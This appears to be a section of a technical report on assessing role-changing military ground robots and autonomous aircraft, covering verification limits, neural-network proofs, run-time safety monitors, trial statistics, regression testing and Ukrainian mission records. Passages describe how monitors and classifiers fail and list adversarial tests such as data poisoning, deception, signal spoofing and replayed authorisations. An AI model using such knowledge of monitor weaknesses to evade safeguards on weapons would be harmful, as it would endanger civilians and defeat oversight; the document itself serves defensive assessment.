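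The designers of the six-mode vehicle did not choose its minimum stays with this guarantee in mind. If Track used one of these two controllers, its 10-second minimum would be slightly too short for the guarantee to hold. A bigger gap is that the vehicle can enter and leave Safe without waiting, so an operator can switch between Haul and Safe as fast as the buttons allow. A minimum stay in Safe would close this gap with little disruption, since the vehicle is standing still in that mode.

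Drills cannot replace mathematical proof. According to *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025), a system can be stable under every repeating pattern of switches and still not be stable under arbitrary switching, so a test team that cycles through the modes in a fixed order could miss a dangerous sequence. But engineers can sometimes prove stability for realistic equipment. In his thesis, *Studies in Hybrid Systems* (1995), Branicky analysed a type of aircraft control system that switches between two conventional controllers. Engineers had previously tested the stability of such systems through extensive simulation, and he proved it for a realistic set of cases.

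### A question no program can always answer

The standard model for a vehicle's modes and motion together is a hybrid automaton, which has a finite list of modes and, within each mode, quantities such as speed that change continuously. In *What's decidable about hybrid automata?*, Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1995) showed that whether a hybrid automaton can ever reach a forbidden state is undecidable in general, which means that any program that tries to decide it will, for some automata, give a wrong answer or never finish.

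Mitra's *Reachability analysis* explains the proof, which works by reduction from the halting problem. A hybrid automaton can simulate a simple computer with two counters. If a program could always decide whether the automaton reaches a forbidden state, it could also decide whether that computer ever stops, which is known to be impossible.

Programs can decide whether an automaton can reach an unsafe state if all its clocks run continuously, but Henzinger and colleagues proved that adding a single stopwatch, a clock that can pause, makes the question undecidable. An authorisation timer that paused whenever the radio link failed would be a stopwatch. Engineers might still prove that a particular vehicle with such a timer is safe, and the model stays finite if the timer counts whole seconds up to a limit. The theorem rules out only a method that works for every hybrid automaton, so an assessor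 should distrust any company that claims to sell one.

Engineers often deliberately overestimate the set of states a system can reach. If even this larger set contains no forbidden state, the system is safe. Lecture slides from Verimag, a French research laboratory, give the example of two aircraft performing a joining manoeuvre. If the calculated regions for the two aircraft overlap, they may collide. But the overlap may exist only because of the overestimate, so engineers must then calculate more precisely or look for an actual collision.

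### ACAS Xu and its 45 networks

Learned components make proof even harder. Much of the early work on verifying them used the same example, a prototype of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype has 45 neural networks and uses one at a time, depending on the situation, including the previous turn advice. Each network takes five numbers about the two aircraft, such as the distance between them, and scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

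Each network has 300 artificial neurons. A neuron passes on its input if the input is positive and otherwise outputs zero. Knowing which neurons pass on their inputs reduces the network to a set of linear equations, which are easy to solve. But 300 neurons with two options each have a 91-digit number of combinations, too many to check one by one. *Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, presents a program that avoids this by keeping both options open for each neuron and splitting the problem into cases only when necessary. According to *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018), the program could handle networks ten times larger than earlier methods could, and the researchers used it to prove safety properties of the ACAS Xu prototype.

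A typical property is that the network does not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. The proof covers every combination of inputs within stated ranges, which no set of test flights could do. But it covers only one network's advice at one moment. Once the aircraft turns, the situation changes, and a different network may give the next advice.

Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran studied the whole loop in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022). They worked backwards from collisions, using rounded values for the aircraft's state, and found that the system could lead an aircraft into one. In one encounter they traced, the system uses four different networks within 12 consecutive steps, while the distance to the intruder falls from about 4,200 feet to 1,800 feet.

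This does not prove that the switching caused the danger, because the networks might have given bad advice even without it. But the earlier proofs about single networks, even taken together, did not prove that the aircraft would avoid a collision. A military vehicle could have the same gap if its makers verified one learned component for driving and another for tracking, but nobody analysed what happens as control passes between them.

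### Neural-network verification in 2026

Today's programs are much faster. Researchers compare them in an annual competition, which grew from eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025) to eleven in 2026. The ACAS Xu networks are now one benchmark among many. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The organisers now set 186 such checks and allow 116 seconds for each, but they still describe neural-network verification as an open problem.

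A buyer who chooses a more accurate image classifier can get weaker proofs about its behaviour. The property usually checked is local robustness, which means that small changes to the pixels of a particular picture never change the network's answer. In one study, researchers tested a network that recognises ten kinds of object, allowing each pixel's brightness to change by up to 2 parts in 255. The network classified 83.5 percent of the original test pictures correctly, but they could prove that the answer was both correct and robust for only 66 percent. A wider version classified 85.4 percent correctly, but the proven share fell to 60.3 percent, and 14 percent of the checks were unfinished after 1,000 seconds.

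The benchmark closest to the detector on the six-mode vehicle is a version of YOLO, a widely used program for finding objects in pictures. To make verification feasible, this version has a much smaller network in place of YOLO's main part, and it uses pictures of only 52 by 52 pixels. Another benchmark covers movements of a robot's camera of about a hundredth of a millimetre, but a camera on a tracked vehicle moves thousands of times further whenever the vehicle hits a stone.

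A proof of local robustness starts from a picture whose correct label someone already knows. It can show that the network still labels a soldier correctly when the picture is slightly darker. Because no formula defines a soldier, the proof cannot show that the network will recognise the next soldier or that it will not mistake a farmer for one. Larger networks and faster programs would not solve this more basic problem.

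Switching between networks also remains hard to verify. One benchmark comes from a database program in which a first network selects which of several others should finish the job. Because the verification tools could not easily handle this switch, the proposers trained one larger network to replace them all. The replacement is easier to verify, but it is a different system from the original. The competition's new specification format, which most of the 2026 benchmarks have adopted, is an improvement because it can describe properties that involve several networks. Some benchmarks also include both a controller and the motion of the machine it controls, though one set of such tasks has only two to six variables.

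The verification tools also make mistakes. In the main track of the 2026 competition, the winning tool solved 3,164 problems and gave one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or as lacking a valid counterexample. Another leading tool solved 2,637 and had 94 such answers. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its makers call it "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI model wrote the code. An assessor told that a network is verified should therefore ask which tool was used and whether a second tool agrees. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that can be checked independently, which would particularly help outsiders because they would not have to trust the tool or its makers.

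### Run-time monitors

Engineers cannot prove much about a large learned component, but they can try to limit the harm it can do. In the Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complicated controller normally runs the machine. A small program monitors the machine and switches control to a simple, well-understood backup before the machine crosses a safety boundary. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) applies the same idea to learned components. The learned component may still behave unexpectedly, but the monitor should prevent this from affecting safety. Ideally, engineers prove that the monitor and the backup work correctly.

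A monitor must act before the vehicle breaks a limit, because the vehicle needs time and space to recover. Suppose the six-mode vehicle must stay inside a marked square. It has a top speed of 3 metres a second and needs 2 metres to stop, and its estimated position may be off by up to 5 metres. The monitor checks ten times a second, so the vehicle can travel another 0.3 metres between checks. The monitor must therefore start braking when the vehicle appears to be 7.3 metres from the edge. An assessor can check each of these numbers separately. None of them depends on how the learned component works, so the calculation still holds after that component is updated, as long as the vehicle's top speed stays the same.

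Handing control to the backup is a change of controller, so Branicky's example applies to it. If the monitor returns control as soon as the vehicle is back within limits, the learned controller may immediately drive towards the edge again, and control may switch rapidly between the two. Requiring the backup to keep control for a minimum time prevents this. The backup must also be safe. Braking is a reasonable backup for a supply robot on an empty track, but not for an aircraft in flight or a vehicle in Evacuate.

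Aviation has a standard for such monitors, F3269. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) presents run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance, the traditional evidence that engineers developed a function carefully enough. It covers functions that are complex or lack such evidence, including commercial products not developed to aerospace standards. The monitor and its backup must still meet the level of assurance that a safety assessment requires, according to the scope in the AI Standards Hub's catalogue. The standard first applied to unmanned aircraft. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who explained its revision, include staff of Boeing and the US aviation regulator.

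The standard moves the burden of proof from the learned component to the monitor. This helps an outside certifier, who can assess a small monitor without seeing the training data. But it works only if the designers can specify the monitor's boundary in advance and all the dangerous behaviour falls outside it.

### From the X-62A to unmanned wingmen

The best-known flights of learned controllers in a fighter aircraft relied on safeguards of this sort. In December 2022, developers working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, loaded their AI software into the X-62A, a modified F-16, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the programme made 21 test flights up to September 2023. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the team began with defensive manoeuvres, went on to dogfights against F-16s with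 human pilots, and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software along the way.

Defence Connect reported that safety pilots stayed aboard to take control in an emergency. The aircraft also has a safety trip system, which disconnects the experimental software if the flight leaves set limits. An official told the Air Force Research Laboratory that this system let the team change an AI agent after a flight and fly the new version within hours without airworthiness problems.

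The 21 flights are strong evidence that safeguards can let engineers fly software they have not proved, but much weaker evidence about the software itself. The team changed nearly 5,000 lines of code per flight on average, so the flights did not test the same version 21 times. An assessor would also want to know how often the trip system or a pilot took over, because flights without takeovers would be better evidence for the software than flights that needed them.

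In a later campaign, the X-62A made 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights, with an infrared sensor supplying target information to the AI agent, according to Military Aerospace's *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors*. The engineers added safety constraints for these flights. Constraints on height or speed would still work regardless of the sensor data, but they would not show whether the agent was intercepting the right aircraft.

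The US Air Force is testing aircraft with no safety pilot aboard. Its collaborative combat aircraft are unmanned jets intended to fly alongside crewed fighters. *US Air Force’s CCA program advances with auto-flying software integration* (Air Force Times, 2026) reports that the service wants them to carry out strikes, reconnaissance and electronic warfare, and to act as decoys. In February 2026, the Air Force announced that it had separated the mission software from the aircraft's hardware in two prototypes, using a common government-owned architecture. On one of them, the YFQ-42A, mission software from Collins Aerospace worked with a flight control system from General Atomics. Taylor's *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software* reports that an operator switched on the autonomy mode from a ground console and sent the aircraft mission-level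 commands for more than four hours.

The programme has moved quickly since then. By September 2026 the General Atomics aircraft was flying with crewed fighters (Trevithick, 2026, *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*). In October a third design, Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A, made its first fully autonomous flight, weeks after Air Force officials announced plans to have 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032 (Stassis, 2026, *Northrop Grumman’s YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight*). Later that month an F-22 took tactical control of Anduril's YFQ-44A in the air (Singsit, 2026, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*).

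Separating flight control software from mission software helps assessors. They can examine the flight control system once, in depth, and place a monitor where the mission software's commands enter it. The monitor can reject any command that would overstress the aircraft or take it out of its permitted area, whichever company wrote the mission software. But the Air Force wants the separation mainly so that it can install new algorithms rapidly, and an aircraft's role depends largely on those algorithms and its payload. Evidence about flying will therefore stay valid longest, while the next update may invalidate evidence about reconnaissance or strikes.

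### What a monitor can measure

A monitor can enforce a rule only if it can measure whether the vehicle is about to break the rule. The table applies this test to five rules for the six-mode vehicle.

| Rule | What the monitor measures | How the monitor could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stay inside the marked square | Position | An enemy fakes the satellite signals |
| Keep the firing circuit open in Haul | Voltage across the circuit | The relay's contacts weld shut, so the monitor detects the breach but cannot end it |
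| Stop firing when the authorisation expires | Elapsed time on board | The commander keeps renewing the authorisation without looking |
| Do not fire with a person aboard | Weight on the stretcher rack | Mud jams the sensor |
| Do not fire at a soldier who is surrendering | Nothing direct, only a classifier's guess | The classifier is wrong |

The failures in the first four rows are familiar engineering problems. A second way of measuring position, such as counting wheel turns, can expose fake satellite signals, and a second relay can open the circuit if the first one sticks. An assessor can also cause each failure on purpose and see how the system responds.

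Whether an attack is lawful can depend on whether a person has surrendered, or on whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. No sensor measures these things, so a commander has to make the legal judgement for a certain area and period, and the monitor can keep the weapon within both. This is a good use of a monitor, and it fits the ICRC's view that users must limit area and duration. But the commander's judgement may no longer hold if conditions change. If a truck full of civilians enters the area after the commander has approved it, every measurement stays within its limits and the monitor lets the gun fire.

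If designers fill this gap with another learned component, such as a classifier that looks for raised hands or civilians, the monitor has the same weakness it was meant to guard against. Suppose the vehicle's detector mistakes a civilian for a soldier in 1 case in 100. A monitor that uses the same detector to check whether the target is a soldier will catch none of these mistakes. A separate classifier with its own camera and the same error rate would reduce them to 1 in 10,000, but only if the two err independently. Smoke or an unfamiliar uniform may well cause both to err at once, and the real figure could then be close to 1 in 100 again.

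A learned classifier can still be useful if the designers let it block a shot but never permit one. If it wrongly reports a surrender, the gun doesn't fire and the crew may lose a target. If it misses a surrender, the other conditions for firing apply as they would without it. However, operators may come to treat the lack of a block as clearance and look less carefully themselves. An assessor can test for this by comparing how often operators stop an unlawful shot with the classifier on and off.

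## Testing across modes

A proof about the mode logic applies only to a model of the vehicle. An assessor has to run the real vehicle to learn how it behaves with mud on its sensors and a tired operator at the screen. For a system that changes role, testers must first list what the trials have to cover, which is more than the six modes alone.

### What the trials must cover

Testers need to try each mode in the conditions where troops will use it, and each of the 14 allowed transitions. Five of these lead to Safe and have no guard. For the other nine, testers should also attempt the transition while its guard is false. The guard from Track to Engage has three conditions (a request from the weapon operator, a current authorisation and an empty stretcher rack), which makes eight combinations to test. The vehicle should enter Engage only when all three conditions are true.

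Testing the 16 forbidden transitions requires trying to cause them. With the vehicle in Haul, a tester can press the Engage button, send the Engage command directly over the control network, send two commands simultaneously, or cut the power briefly and see which mode the vehicle restarts in. The Department of Defense's guidebook on developmental testing calls this failure path testing. It recommends fuzz testing, which uses random inputs, and trying to provoke race conditions, in which the outcome depends on which of two events happens first.

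Testers also have to decide the correct response beforehand. Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues (2025), in *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development*, cite earlier research which found that expected results were easier to obtain for a component's normal behaviour than for its abnormal behaviour. The six-mode table has this problem, because it forbids the vehicle to go from Haul to Engage but doesn't specify whether a vehicle that receives such a command should ignore it, warn the operator or go to Safe.

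Trials of single transitions can miss faults that depend on what the vehicle did earlier. For example, the vehicle can enter Track from Observe or from Engage. If it comes from Engage, the software may have failed to clear the authorisation to fire at the previous object. When the operator picks a new object, the vehicle could then re-enter Engage on the old authorisation. Tests that always enter Track from Observe would not reveal this fault.

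Testers should therefore try sequences of two consecutive transitions as well. To count them, multiply the ways into each mode by the ways out.

| Mode | Ways in | Ways out | Two-transition sequences through it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haul | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Evacuate | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Observe | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Track | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Engage | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Safe | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 14 | 14 | 30 |

There are 67 possible sequences of three transitions and 148 of four, so testers soon cannot cover every sequence as histories get longer. Designers can help by making the vehicle clear its working memory at every transition, except for a short list of items such as its position and fault log. An assessor can check this by comparing the memory before and after each transition. But no reset removes the physical effects of earlier operation, such as a hot gun barrel, a low battery or mud on the lens.

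### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a transition goes wrong with probability p on each trial. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. Testers want to be sure that a vehicle with a failure rate as high as p would rarely get through, so they require that chance to be at most 5 percent:

`(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05`

Taking logarithms gives the number of trials:

`n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)`

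To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent, testers need 299 trials with no failures. This number is ln(0.05) divided by ln(0.99), or −2.9957 divided by −0.01005, which is 298.07, rounded up. For small failure rates, 3 divided by the failure rate is a good approximation.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials for each | All 14 transitions | All 30 sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
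| 1 percent | 299 | 4,186 | 8,970 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 | 41,930 | 89,850 |

Allowing 1 percent of mode changes to fail is a loose standard. If an army had 100 of these vehicles and each changed mode 20 times a day, about 20 changes would fail every day.

Even this standard is hard to demonstrate. A vehicle that failed once in 1,000 tries at every transition would be ten times better than required but would have only a 1.5 percent chance of completing all 4,186 trials without a failure. For a 90 percent chance, it would need a failure rate of about 1 in 40,000. Many good vehicles will therefore fail at least one trial, and an assessor should find out what the test team did next. A plan that allows one failure in each set needs 473 trials per transition, and the team must choose it in advance. If the team starts with 299 trials and extends the set to 473 only after a failure, a vehicle with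 a 1 percent failure rate has a 7.6 percent chance of passing, instead of 5 percent.

Each trial also takes extra time because the vehicle has to reach the right mode first. The shortest trip that starts and ends in Safe and uses every allowed transition has 25 transitions, and the minimum stays in Haul, Observe and Track add up to eight and a half minutes. On a workshop bench, 299 such trips take about 42 hours. Outdoors, if testers need 20 minutes to set up, run and reset each trial, the 4,186 trials take about 174 eight-hour days.

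### Three assumptions behind the rule

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that test conditions resemble real use, and that the software stays the same. Testers can come close to meeting all three assumptions for the hand-written mode logic. The logic depends on a few known inputs, which they can vary deliberately, and they can confirm that the installed version has not changed.

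Each assumption is weaker for the learned detector. If testers drive past the same parked truck 299 times in the same light, the detector receives nearly the same picture each time and will probably give the same answer. Suppose a team spreads its 299 trials over 13 days, 23 a day, and the weather determines the outcome so completely that all the trials on any one day agree. The team then has only 13 independent trials. If none of them fails, it has shown a failure rate below 20.6 percent, rather than below the 1 percent in its report.

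Nobody has a complete list of the conditions that affect a learned detector. The Department of Defense's guidebook lists factors such as sun angle, vegetation, snow, bystanders and enemy behaviour, and estimates that their combinations could easily number in the billions or trillions. A failure rate applies to the mixture of conditions in which it was measured. If nine tenths of the trials took place in daylight, a detector that often fails at night could still have a low overall failure rate.

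The software changes whenever the developers retrain the detector. Some learned components also continue learning in service. The guidebook gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and then learns to avoid brown surfaces. A supply run could therefore change how the same vehicle later moves in Observe, without any update. The guidebook also describes "catastrophic forgetting", in which new learning eventually replaces nearly all of the original training. The danger is greatest where common situations crowd out rare but important ones, as with ground robots that spend nearly all their time on supply and very little in combat. An assessor should ask the makers to switch off learning in service, since otherwise the vehicle may no longer behave as it did when tested.

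Memory creates a similar difficulty in language-model agents. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that an agent which retains information is not the same test article from one week to the next.

### Ways to cut the number of trials

Testers can begin by choosing test conditions more efficiently. Suppose four conditions, each with three values, affect the transition from Observe to Track. Testing every combination would take 81 trials, but nine are enough to form a covering array, a set of trials that includes every pair of values from different conditions at least once.

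| Trial | Light | Ground | Radio link | Load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | Clear | Empty |
| 2 | Day | Mud | Weak | Half |
| 3 | Day | Snow | Interrupted | Full |
| 4 | Dusk | Dry | Weak | Full |
| 5 | Dusk | Mud | Interrupted | Empty |
| 6 | Dusk | Snow | Clear | Half |
| 7 | Night | Dry | Interrupted | Half |
| 8 | Night | Mud | Clear | Full |
| 9 | Night | Snow | Weak | Empty |

Covering every pair of condition values across all 14 transitions takes 126 trials, compared with 1,134 for every combination. The reduction grows with the number of conditions. Ten yes/no conditions have 1,024 combinations, but six trials can cover every pair of values.

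The method is reliable only if one or two conditions are enough to trigger a fault. The nine trials cover 36 of the 108 combinations of three values, and they miss a fault that needs night, mud and an interrupted link together. The fault must also appear every time its conditions occur, because one trial has little chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in 100 attempts. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues describe a project that combined combinatorial testing with random sampling to find weaknesses in software that monitors a system's health.

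A team can combine the array with the zero-failure rule by running all nine trials 34 times, which gives 306 trials for the transition. If none fails, the team can claim a failure rate below 1 percent for the whole mixture of conditions. But only 34 of those trials took place at night in mud, so the team can claim only that the failure rate there is below 8.4 percent. An assessor whose army fights at night in mud should ask for the figure for those conditions.

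Risk-weighted allocation puts more trials where a failure would do more harm. Testers might require a failure rate below 0.1 percent for the three transitions into and out of Engage and below 1 percent for the other 11, which would take 12,274 trials instead of 41,930. This assumes the dangers are ranked correctly. The transition from Haul to Observe could be ranked too low because it looks harmless, even though every route from Haul to Engage passes through it.

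In search-based scenario generation, a program runs the vehicle in simulation and uses the results so far to choose the next scenario, moving toward failures and near misses. Suppose the tracker loses its object when the sun is low. Testing every whole degree of sun height from 0 to 90 takes 91 runs, while a search that halves the range each time finds the angle where tracking fails in about seven, if there is only one such angle. Searching also suits the timing of a transition, where a fault may occur only if a casualty arrives within a particular tenth of a second. The guidebook recommends automated searches even for components whose inner workings nobody fully understands, but notes that they require sufficiently representative simulations. Testers can't use the results in the zero-failure formula, because the program chose the scenarios to make the vehicle fail.

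Simulators can also run thousands of ordinary trials, including some too dangerous to stage, such as firing near people. The guidebook advises testers to use a government-owned simulator, run the vehicle's actual software in it, and compare both the average and the spread of its results with those of live trials. It recommends using simulation to supplement live testing, never to replace it.

The arithmetic supports that view. If the vehicle fails in the field, either the simulated vehicle failed in the same scenario or the simulator was wrong, so the field failure rate could be as high as the simulated failure rate plus the simulator's error rate. Suppose thousands of simulated trials put the simulated failure rate close to zero, and testers then repeat 59 of the scenarios in the field and every outcome matches. By the zero-failure rule, 59 matches show only that the simulator is wrong in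 fewer than 5 percent of cases. To get below 1 percent, the testers need 299 matched field trials, the same number they wanted to avoid. Using one set of 299 for all 14 transitions would save 3,887 field trials, but the testers would have to assume that the simulator is about equally accurate for each transition. A simulator that models driving well may model the recoil of a gun poorly.

Bayesian methods let testers count earlier data. Testers start with a range of beliefs about the failure rate and narrow it as results arrive. If they initially regard every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, they need 298 trials without failure to be 95 percent sure that the rate is below 1 percent, almost the same number as before. If an earlier version of the vehicle has already completed 200 trials without failure, they need only 198 new ones when each old trial gets half the weight of a new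 one, and 98 when it gets full weight.

The result depends on the weight given to the earlier trial data. That weight is a judgement about how similar the two versions are. Full weight may be reasonable for an unchanged relay, but the right weight for a retrained detector could be close to zero. An outsider should ask to see the result without the earlier data and check that the developer handed over all the old trials, including any that went badly.

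### New places and enemy interference

The guidebook illustrates its warning about unplanned uses with the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for static targets such as buildings. Operators later developed techniques for hitting moving vehicles with it. In another example, a ground vehicle designed for American roads with full markings has to drive in the United Kingdom, or on roads with no markings.

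Some test results remain valid when the surroundings change. If the six-mode vehicle moves from summer fields to snow, testers need to repeat the braking and detection trials. They can probably keep the results for the authorisation timer, although they should check that the battery and relays work in the cold. To decide which trials to repeat, they need a record of the conditions each earlier result depended on.

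Enemy interference is harder to deal with, because the enemy picks the conditions. Suppose the detector fails on one camouflage pattern in 1,000. Random trials would show a low failure rate, but an enemy who discovers the pattern can paint it on every truck. No number of random trials can rule this out, so testers need people who look for such weaknesses. The Department of Defense, in its manual on operational testing, requires that live-fire tests include four kinds of attack on AI: poisoning its data, questioning it to obtain information, deceiving it and extracting information from it. For a vehicle that changes role, testers should also attack the transitions. They can jam the radio link in every mode, fake the satellite signals while the vehicle is changing mode, and replay a recorded authorisation to see whether the vehicle accepts it twice.

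Armies may struggle to stage such tests. Surveillance satellites now persistently undermine the security of outdoor trials, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Test and Evaluation (T&E)* guidance, updated in January 2026. The ministry also expects that realistic jamming and other signals will not be easy to reproduce on British ranges. Civilian methods only partly solve the problem. In *Software-Defined Defence*, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) argue that methods proven in cars and factories still need validation under adversarial conditions, which their developers never had to consider.

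### Testing again after an update

Regression testing means repeating earlier tests after a change to check whether anything that worked before has stopped working. Sofia and colleagues write that armies buy hardware on a timescale of decades but must update its software and AI models within days or hours. The 174 days of field trials in the example would be out of date long before they ended, so testers need to know which earlier results still hold after an update.

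Suppose the developers retrain the six-mode vehicle's detector because the vehicle keeps braking for bushes in Haul mode. They only want to improve the driving, but the vehicle uses the same detector to pick out targets. Safe is the only mode that doesn't use the detector, so the other five need retesting. Every allowed transition needs retesting too, since each one starts or ends in one of those five modes.

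| Earlier result | After the detector changes |
|---|---|
| Removing the arming plug breaks the firing circuit | Keep |
| The vehicle refuses to enter Engage without an authorisation | Keep, if the mode software is identical |
| The vehicle reaches Safe within 2 seconds of losing the link in Engage | Repeat, if the detector and the mode software share a processor |
| The vehicle brakes for people in Haul and Evacuate | Repeat |
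| The detector picks out the right objects in Observe, Track and Engage | Repeat |
| Operators notice when the vehicle proposes a wrong target | Repeat, because the new detector may make different mistakes |

When a new detector is installed, testers can reuse more of their earlier results if they recorded separately, for each trial, whether the vehicle changed mode correctly and whether it then behaved correctly in the new mode. Usually only the mode-change results are still valid. A team that recorded only "pass" can't separate the two and may have to repeat all 4,186 trials.

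The third row of the table shows how a new detector can affect software that nobody has changed. A larger network may need more computing time, and if it shares a processor with the mode software, the vehicle may switch to Safe too late. A separate processor for the mode software would prevent this delay. The makers could also install one detector for driving and another for targeting, so that an update for bushes would not affect targeting. They would then have two learned components to train and test, and the vehicle would need more computing power.

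The quickest way to start retesting a detector is to run it on stored pictures, since a computer can process thousands of them in minutes. However, a better overall score can hide new mistakes. Suppose the old version misjudged 300 of 10,000 pictures and the new one misjudges 200. Of those 200 mistakes, 120 may be on pictures that the old version got right. If many of those 120 show people lying on the ground, the update has made the vehicle more dangerous around casualties. An assessor should ask for a list of the new mistakes, sorted by the mode in which each would matter. Even when the list is short, field trials are still necessary, because technical measures of a module or system may not correlate directly with its performance in operations, as the American think tank CNAS (2025) points out.

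Testers can also easily repeat attempts to cause forbidden transitions, at least those they can send as commands on a test bench. The guidebook advises teams to keep these negative tests in the set they run after every code change. Testers could try all 16 forbidden transitions overnight, each in several ways.

### Current American and British guidance

The Department of Defense's manual, DoDM 5000.101, is binding on American operational testers, although the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can approve exceptions for the systems that the office oversees. Several of its requirements bear on a system that changes role:

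- Test plans must explain when, how and how often the developers train each model, and identify the testing, regression and validation that follow.
- Testers must identify which aspects of performance are changing and how those changes relate to earlier tests.
- They must define the whole space of operation, collect evidence and explain how the system performs across it.
- They must automate tests as far as possible, including regression tests.
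- The overall test strategy must include a plan for monitoring the system and identifying changes that may call for more testing.

Under the manual, testers should also consider each model in a system and the models' combined outcomes. This would help when testing a vehicle that used separate detectors for driving and targeting. The manual excludes reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, so it would not cover a driving program trained that way.

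The manual, as issued in December 2024, does not require testing of transitions between modes and sets no minimum number of trials. Its closest provision requires testers to support the ability of systems already in service to return to earlier versions or "safer modes" if performance becomes a problem. In the six-mode vehicle, that would cover the five transitions to Safe. A test team could argue that the "space of operation" includes transitions and add them to its plan, but it could also test each mode separately and still follow the manual.

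The guidebook comes closer to addressing the problem. It warns that a system is harder to integrate when its tasks, inputs or outputs change often, because its parts and its human teammates then have to respond differently. But programmes don't have to follow the guidebook's advice.

The British guidance is a statement of aims. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) wants to combine simulation, range trials and data from exercises and operations, and to make test data easy to find and reuse. It expects that some systems may need updates within minutes or hours. The guidance doesn't mention modes or transitions, and it sets no test that a system must pass. The summary page, MOD's *Future Advantage Through Evaluation (FATE)* (2024), describes the initiatives as "shared without prejudice or commitment", and they still need approval.

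One of those aims could weaken outside assessment. The ministry wants to move from testing performance to "coaching it", with testers giving continuous feedback to the people who design and use a system. Testers would find faults earlier, and one who joined the project at the start could insist on a complete mode table. But testers who have spent two years helping to improve a vehicle have a stake in its success, so someone else should choose the final trials and keep the test pictures.

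## Accident investigations and the record of fielded systems

Testers choose the conditions of a trial, and the trial covers little of the system's working life. Once troops use a system, units keep records of its missions, and a serious accident may lead to an inquiry. Ukraine's use of ground robots has produced the largest record so far of machines that armies use for both supply and combat, though it has little detail about individual missions. Accident investigators study far fewer events but can reconstruct them almost second by second.

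### Ukraine's mission counts

Ukrainian units plan and report robot missions in DELTA, the armed forces' battlefield-management software. The monthly totals up to August come from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Robots at work* (2026), and the October figure comes from the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026).

| Month in 2026 | Supply and evacuation missions | Average per day |
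|---|---|---|
| January | 7,511 | 242 |
| February | 7,960 | 284 |
| March | 9,072 | 293 |
| April | 11,028 | 368 |
| May | 14,059 | 454 |
| June | 16,664 | 555 |
| July | 19,940 | 643 |
| August | 25,143 | 811 |
| October | 31,398 | 1,013 |

The ministry puts the total up to early September at about 112,000. Some of the growth may come from wider reporting. According to Ukrinform's *Ground-based robotic systems carry out more than 50,000 logistics, evacuation missions*, the number of units reporting robot missions rose from 117 to 230 in the first five months of the year. That works out to about 64 missions per reporting unit in January and 61 in May, so the average unit was reporting no more missions in May than in January.

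Units also have a reason to report their missions, because they earn points that they can spend on drones and other equipment. ArmyInform's *DELTA expands* (2026) describes the scheme, in which someone verifies the result of each mission and the software then calculates the points. In two weeks of December 2025, 4,300 supply missions and about 60 evacuations were verified. This gives an outsider some assurance that the deliveries took place, but it is not evidence that the robots behaved as specified on the way.

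The scheme counts successful missions, but calculating a failure rate also requires the number of attempts. OKDIARIO's *Tras el récord de 17.000 misiones completadas en junio* (2026) notes that the ministry announced the June total without giving the number of robots lost or missions failed. Other sources offer only hints. DevDroid's chief executive, Yurii Poritskyi, estimated in NV's *How Ukrainian ground robots fight, deliver weapons, and save lives* (2026) that a robot typically survives seven or eight trips before something hits it. At that rate, 112,000 missions would mean about 15,000 hits, although crews can repair some of the damaged robots. These figures don't separate failures caused by mines from those caused by faults in the robot.

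### The share of combat

The ministry's totals cover only supply and evacuation, so they cannot show how much of the robots' work is combat. Bidochko's 2 percent figure comes from the 3rd Assault Brigade, where about 95 percent of tasks are supply or evacuation. *Drones, Robots and the New Cost of War* (Bidochko, 2026) describes these two tasks as the overwhelming majority of missions nationally. In 2025, however, a Ukrainian officer told a briefing that supply and evacuation made up only 47 percent of missions (Small Wars Journal, 2025). The mix of work may have changed since then, or he may have counted differently, for example by treating engineering tasks such as mine-laying separately.

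If the brigade's proportions held everywhere, October's supply and evacuation missions would imply roughly 660 combat missions that month, enough for a useful study of armed robots if assessors could see the records. But brigades differ widely. According to Bidochko, the 3rd Assault Brigade reports that robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations. UA.News, relaying an RBC-Ukraine report that cites soldiers of the Lava regiment, puts robots' share of all medical evacuations at no more than 0.3 percent. Assessors should therefore not apply one brigade's figures to another.

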